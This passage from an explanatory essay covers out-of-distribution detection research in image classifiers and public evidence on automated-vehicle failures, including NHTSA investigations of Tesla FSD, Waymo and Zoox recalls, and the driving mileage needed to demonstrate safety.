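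Rozumnyi and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of known images. With EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, the best of 21 detection methods wrongly accepted 1.2% of the images in a set of plants, 16.9% of those in NINCO (one of OpenOOD's near sets), and 65.0% of the 655 new images. Every ordinary classifier they tried accepted at least 64.4% of the new images.

These images, like those in ImageNet-A, are difficult because of how they were selected. People had already mistaken them for members of known classes, whereas many unknown objects on a road look nothing like a vehicle. The annotators couldn't settle on an answer for another 980 of the 2,597.

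A further experiment shows more about what the detectors lack. Networks such as CLIP compare an image with a list of names, so Rozumnyi and colleagues could add things outside the 1,000 classes to the list. The detector rejects an image if the added names account for too much of its total similarity to all the names. The table shows the share of unknown images that the detector still accepted, for the best network, SigLIP 2, and on average for eight networks. The first row uses the best detection method without added names.

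| Names added | SigLIP 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words far from the known classes | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, listed by a language model | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| The 522 correct names | 6.0% | 13.8% |

So the networks can distinguish most of these objects from the known classes if they are given the objects' names. This weakens the reply that a system needn't cover every case, since the most effective way to detect the unknown objects was to list them in advance. A list still takes much less work to make than a set of labelled photographs, and a language model can write most of it. But even with a list of 19,600 names, the networks failed to detect about half of the images.

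### A dog among cats, planes and trucks

Li, Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between what the detectors measure and what people want to know. The softmax score measures how strongly the classifier prefers one of its classes, and the energy score measures how high its class scores are overall. An ordinary image can score badly because it is blurred or ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can score well. Distance methods measure whether an image has unusual features, but the network learned those features only to separate the known classes.

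To demonstrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network could label all its training images without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so the two had similar features. An ideal compressor of the labels would also leave out that distinction, because it wouldn't save Alice any bits.

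A simple classifier trained on ImageNet networks' features of both known and unknown images, an advantage no real detector has, still could not separate the two cleanly on the harder test sets. Using only the most relevant feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than ten points on average. But those directions were different for each set of unknown images, so nobody could choose them without having the unknown images first.

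Rozumnyi and colleagues' result with the correct names doesn't contradict this. SigLIP 2 learned from captions, which mention far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, so its features contain distinctions that ImageNet's labels never required. Li, Lu and colleagues are right that a good result on one kind of unknown object doesn't carry over to another. But they go too far, in practical terms, when they call detecting unfamiliar images with supervised classifiers fundamentally flawed, because a detector that lets through only 1.2% of plant pictures is useful if the unfamiliar images will be of plants.

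### When detection can be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, analyzes the problem mathematically. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The learner receives n labelled images of known classes and none of unknown classes. Detection is *learnable* if, as n grows, a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that its set of classifiers allows, at a rate that holds for every permitted combination of sources of known-class and unknown-class images.

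Whether this is possible depends on which combinations are permitted:

- If known and unknown images can overlap, meaning that the same picture could come from either source, detection isn't learnable in general. A grey shape in the distance may be a car or a boulder. The best response depends on how common boulders are, and pictures of cars contain no information about that.
- If they can't overlap, detection is learnable with fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.
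- If there are only finitely many possible sources of known images, detection is learnable if and only if a *compatibility condition* holds. Roughly, one classifier must be nearly the best available both on the known images and on every permitted kind of unknown image.

Because the number of possible digital photographs is finite, a learner could in principle meet the second condition by memorising the known images in its training set and rejecting everything else. It would never accept an unknown image, and it would wrongly reject known ones at a rate equal to the missing mass, which falls to zero as n grows. But with Yuille and Liu's 10³⁹ possible images, n would have to be impossibly large.

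Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in both class and style, which fits the contrast between the plants and the fish. They also conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. When they drop the requirement that the same rate hold for every case, several of the negative results become positive. The drawback of this weaker guarantee is that the number of images needed can depend on facts about the sources that the developer doesn't know.

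### A new kind of object, or a familiar one in fog

In the standard tests, a detector for a classifier trained on the three vehicle classes should flag a horse but not a car in fog, which still belongs to a known class. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors do this by adding distorted photographs, artistic renditions and the ImageNet-V2 pictures to the set of known images. On the near test sets, most methods lost more than ten points of AUROC. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability method fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The detectors tended to flag known objects in new conditions as unknown.

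Zhang, Yang and colleagues regard an alarm on a blurred image of a known class as a fault, since a person would still call a blurred dog a dog. But the ResNet-50 classified only 54% of the enlarged set of known images correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones. An alarm on an image the classifier got wrong would be useful to a driver, but the test counts it as a mistake. The benchmark measures how well a detector recognises new classes, and a method's score on it may not show how well the method flags the classifier's errors.

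Fog is also easier to handle than a single strange object, because it affects many images in a row. If a system raises an alarm for a whole foggy stretch, the classifier is wrong about 60% of the images covered, using the error rate from the earlier example. In the example with unknown objects, only 1% or 2% of the alarms were for images the classifier got wrong. A separate check for poor visibility, such as the one in Tesla's driver-assistance software, is therefore easier than detecting unknown objects.

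Neither kind of alarm covers an object that the vision system has failed to detect. The system computes unknown-object scores only for objects it has detected and is classifying. If it treats an overturned lorry as part of the background, it has no object to score, and a visibility check would not raise an alarm on a clear day.

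## Evidence from cars on public roads

Tesla's driver-assistance software checks for poor visibility, but US regulators suspect that the check fails in glare, fog and dust. Their files on Tesla and other companies are the most direct public evidence of what automated vehicles miss in traffic. A crash record proves that a failure can occur, but it rarely shows how often the failure occurs or which part of the system caused it.

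### What a crash record can show

Calculating a failure rate requires a full count of the failures and the number of miles driven in the same conditions. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. But companies don't always know about their own crashes. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of another a month later from federal investigators, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Espeland (2026) presented NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes involving automated driving systems, but gave only descriptive statistics and explicitly made no safety claims.

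Establishing the cause is even harder. An automated car has to detect and identify what is around it (*perception*), predict what those things will do, and choose an action (*planning*). A car that hits a stationary van may have failed to detect the van, wrongly predicted that it would drive off, or given braking too low a priority. Only the failure to detect the van is directly relevant to the argument about classifiers.

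When a supervised car crashes because it didn't brake, the person supervising it also failed to brake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, examined two fatal crashes in which Fords using the hands-free BlueCruise system failed to stop for stationary vehicles. It concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes, which helps explain the drivers' failure to brake but not the system's.

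Even a proven perception failure in fog, for example, doesn't show that the training images lacked fog. The network may have trained on thousands of foggy images and still do badly in fog, or the camera image may have contained too little information for any network to use.

The records also cover two very different kinds of vehicle. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that works on most roads, but a person has to watch and take over when necessary. Waymo and Zoox run driverless taxis that operate only in approved areas and conditions. Tesla relies solely on cameras, while other autonomous vehicles add radar or lidar, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Lidar measures distances with laser light, so it can detect an obstacle that the classifier can't name. A failure of one kind of vehicle is therefore weak evidence about the other.

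### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the Tesla case in October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which listed four crashes. In each, a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in a post quoted by Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* that vision had become so good that radar made the overall signal noisier. As part of the change, Tesla introduced a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

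By March 2026, investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the investigation and gives the main findings. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

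Of the crashes in the public record, these additional ones most closely resemble the misses expected under the pessimistic argument. The system lost track of the car ahead, and the visibility check, a second safeguard, also failed to warn the driver in time.

Tesla began developing an update to the check on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. Tesla estimates that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It doesn't claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it would have affected the other six. NHTSA believes its list of crashes may be incomplete, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept the company from identifying such crashes consistently.

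On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA opened an *engineering analysis* under the same title. This kind of deeper investigation often precedes a recall but doesn't itself establish a defect. This one covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA's concern now extends to the updated version of the check.

In its next letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks almost exactly the questions raised by the argument about training data. For two versions of the visibility check, Tesla has to state the size of the training, validation and test sets, and how many examples in each show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also has to report the number of correct and false alarms and supply ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers the check. NHTSA also asks for the greatest distances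 at which the driving system as a whole can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

NHTSA asks Tesla to justify its public claim that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". Tesla based this claim on its global fleet driving half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that pace, the fleet covers about 200 million miles a day, so some car in it will meet almost any situation sooner or later. But for the network to learn from that situation, someone has to notice it, save the recording and label it correctly, and training then has to change what the network does. Tesla's trouble with identifying even its own crashes suggests that these steps aren't automatic.

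Rarity is also a doubtful explanation for these crashes. NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, and a fleet of this size must have recorded them many times. There are at least three other possibilities. Tesla may have labelled too few of the recordings. The cameras may not capture enough in strong glare, in which case more training images wouldn't help, though better processing of the raw signal might. (Tesla said in April 2025 that it could eliminate the effect of glare by "direct photon-counting", and NHTSA has asked for the test results.) Or Tesla may have made the check less sensitive to avoid false alarms. NHTSA also asks about this in its letter, including any trade-offs from changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

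Even when the visibility check works correctly, its warning may not alert the driver. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of such replies confidential. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was reportedly in use. They also questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records. Nobody can attribute these crashes to the visibility problem without knowing the conditions in which they happened and seeing the system's data.

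In a separate investigation, NHTSA counted 58 incidents in which Teslas using FSD broke traffic laws, for instance by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. This total also can't serve as a count of classification errors, because a car may run a red light either because it didn't recognise the signal or because it recognised it and planned badly.

### Stopped vehicles in the lane ahead

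Crashes into stopped vehicles are a better test of whether systems fail only in unusual conditions. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device for existing cars. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that steers within a lane and controls the speed. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the five crashes killed three people and injured 11.

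One of the crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that other developers had modified. NHTSA still has to establish which hardware and software each car was using.

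The company had already warned on its website that stationary vehicles in the same lane can affect its cruise control. NHTSA describes the crashes as failures to detect *or respond to* vehicles ahead, so it is unclear whether the system detected the police car. Many driver-assistance systems have historically given little weight to radar echoes from stationary objects, because road signs and bridges produce them all the time. Such a system can hit a stopped car that its sensors picked up.

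NHTSA found some similar behaviour in videos of crashes involving Avride, which tests automated cars in Dallas and Austin. Some of its cars failed to slow down or stop for slow or stationary vehicles. Parked police cars and queues of traffic are common, so these cases give at least as much reason to worry about unreliable responses to common objects as about the endless variety of rare ones.

### What the driverless taxis got wrong

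When a company recalls its driverless software in the United States, it has to describe the defect to NHTSA. Four recalls since late 2025 concern situations that vary widely or occur rarely:

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses | The cars decided that they were in the bus's way |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | An empty car drove into a flooded road | The car detected the water and slowed, but didn't stop |
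| Waymo, July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered construction zones on freeways | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | An empty car drove into the scene of a fire | The software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on 20 April the car detected floodwater that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed. The car had therefore detected the possible danger but made the wrong decision about it. This suggests that the incident was not simply a case of missing training data, although it looks like one. The car may still have misjudged the depth, which is partly a matter of perception.

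The construction-zone events involve recognition more clearly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in which its cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. A month later, on a single day, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both.

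Seven cars making the same mistake in a day also shows how fleets differ from human drivers. All the cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next one to arrive probably will too, but a single fix can be sent to all of them. Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and finished by 29 June.

Zoox's smoke case fits the pessimistic argument best. On 20 June 2026, heavy smoke hid a fire scene that had no cones around it. The car entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it out. Nobody was hurt. Zoox says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that it found no similar event in its records and released improved software on 15 July.

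The Good–Turing estimate uses events seen exactly once as evidence of kinds that haven't appeared yet. One event among 105 cars is too little data to calculate a useful rate, but it shows that a vehicle with sensors besides cameras can still meet a condition its developers haven't adequately covered. It also shows that the "fixed number of bits" in the pessimistic argument stays fixed only until the next update, which took 25 days in this case.

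### A repair that may not have worked

An update can also introduce a failure. Waymo's cars already had rules to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and says that the behaviour caused no collisions. It finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025.

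In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a repair worked. Most of the school-bus incidents identified in its earlier investigation had happened after the repair. NHTSA says it still has to identify the cause of these later incidents. They may come from the original fault, a new one, or several unrelated ones, and nothing yet establishes that the cars failed to detect the buses.

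Guessing the cause would have been misleading in one of the later cases. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on a clear morning in January 2026. The car prompted a remote employee to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

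The car stopped and asked a person, which is roughly what researchers recommend for uncertain cases, but the person's answer was wrong. A system that hands difficult images to a human depends on that person's accuracy and on how well they can see the scene, in this case from another state.

### How the crash rates compare with human drivers

A list of failures doesn't show how many crashes the same cars avoided, so researchers compare crash rates per mile. The most detailed peer-reviewed work, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It uses the reports that NHTSA requires for Waymo's crashes, and police-reported crashes and mileage for similar vehicles on similar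 roads in the same places for the human benchmark.

Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes of this type were 96% less frequent than in the benchmark (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

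This is strong evidence against the idea that unavoidable gaps in training make automated cars more dangerous than people. A human driver can recognise an overturned lorry in smoke and still cause a crash by looking at a phone. A system that occasionally fails in strange conditions can be safer overall than a human driver if it makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

The study has limits, however. Police never hear about some human crashes, so the benchmark is partly an estimate. Its authors work for the company whose cars they assessed, although the crash reports are public. Its mileage data end before any of the events in the four recalls. The comparison covers four places with mostly mild weather where Waymo had chosen to operate. It groups crashes by type and not by driving conditions, so a low overall crash rate could hide a high one in smoke or floodwater, much like the average error in the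 fog example. The result applies to one company's whole system of sensors, maps and operating limits, and doesn't transfer to supervised systems that use only cameras.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to compare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how much in *Driving to Safety*. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If r is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

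(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than the benchmark, its perfect record has to be so long that a fleet with exactly the benchmark rate would have matched it at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it rises to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate.

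The 56.7 million miles in the Waymo study fall well short of the distance needed to test the death rate. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles and would have a 54% chance of causing none. Testing the rate of injury crashes takes far fewer miles. If people have three injury crashes per million miles, a million miles without one is enough for the same confidence.

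Large fleets have made RAND's 275 million miles easier to reach than it looked in 2016. If each of the 3,871 cars in Waymo's freeway recall drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover that distance in just under two years. But the formula assumes that r stays the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks is strictly testing a series of different systems, and the school-bus case shows that a new release can behave worse than the last. Developers can still combine the miles if they have reason, apart from the mileage itself, to think that most updates help.

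The calculation also applies to an average over driving conditions. Proving the same limit for fog alone would take 275 million miles in fog. If one mile in a thousand is foggy, that means 275 billion miles of ordinary driving, which is impractical. Developers therefore deliberately look for difficult cases.

### How developers look for rare cases

One method is to search the fleet's recordings. In a 2021 talk, Karpathy, then at Tesla, described 221 *triggers*, which are conditions that make a car save a short video. A trigger might be a driver braking hard when the software detected no reason to brake, or a detection that flickers on and off. Software then labels the video using later frames, since a car that disappears in a cloud of dust usually reappears a second later. Developers retrain the network on the new examples, install it without letting it control the car, and look for remaining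 errors.

This is a sensible response to the missing-mass calculation, because it collects rare images without labelling all the common ones. The public evidence for it is mostly the companies' own descriptions. It can also fail when the network never detects an object and the driver doesn't react, because there may then be no flicker or sudden braking to set off a trigger. This was the situation until impact in the crashes where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead.

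Simulation can produce events that a fleet hasn't encountered. Scanlon and colleagues (2021) at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. These results are impressive for planning and reaction time, but they are weaker evidence about perception because a simulated car can only miss things that the simulation makes hard to see.

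Generated scenes are meant to fill that gap by providing the sensor data as well. In 2026, Waymo presented a *world model*, a network that generates matching camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Such scenes could supply a level of a factor that is entirely missing from the training data, which more dry-road recordings can't do. But the demonstrations show only that the scenes look plausible, and generated smoke, like artificial fog, may differ from real smoke. Showing that the scenes help would require testing whether cars trained on them fail less often in real smoke.

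Other sensors can detect things that a camera misses. Radar works through fog and dust far better than a camera does, and lidar doesn't depend on daylight. Tesla's files apparently include an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to the limits of using cameras alone and has asked for everything related to it. The contents aren't public, so the title proves little. Waymo's low crash rate may partly reflect its extra sensors, but Waymo's cars also differ from Teslas in their maps, remote staff and choice of roads, so the rate doesn't show whether the sensors help. Thick smoke scatters lidar's light too, and when two sensors disagree, the software has to choose between them, which was part of Musk's objection to radar.

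The remaining method is to keep the car out of conditions it can't handle. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this brings the target closer to the source instead of extending the source to cover the target. Waymo did this on the day of the flood by restricting its cars at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It also stopped freeway trips until it had dealt with the construction zones.

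With operating limits, the car doesn't have to recognise every hazard, but someone has to predict where the hazards will be. A month after Waymo imposed its flood restrictions, videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. The company then suspended service in Dallas and five other cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.
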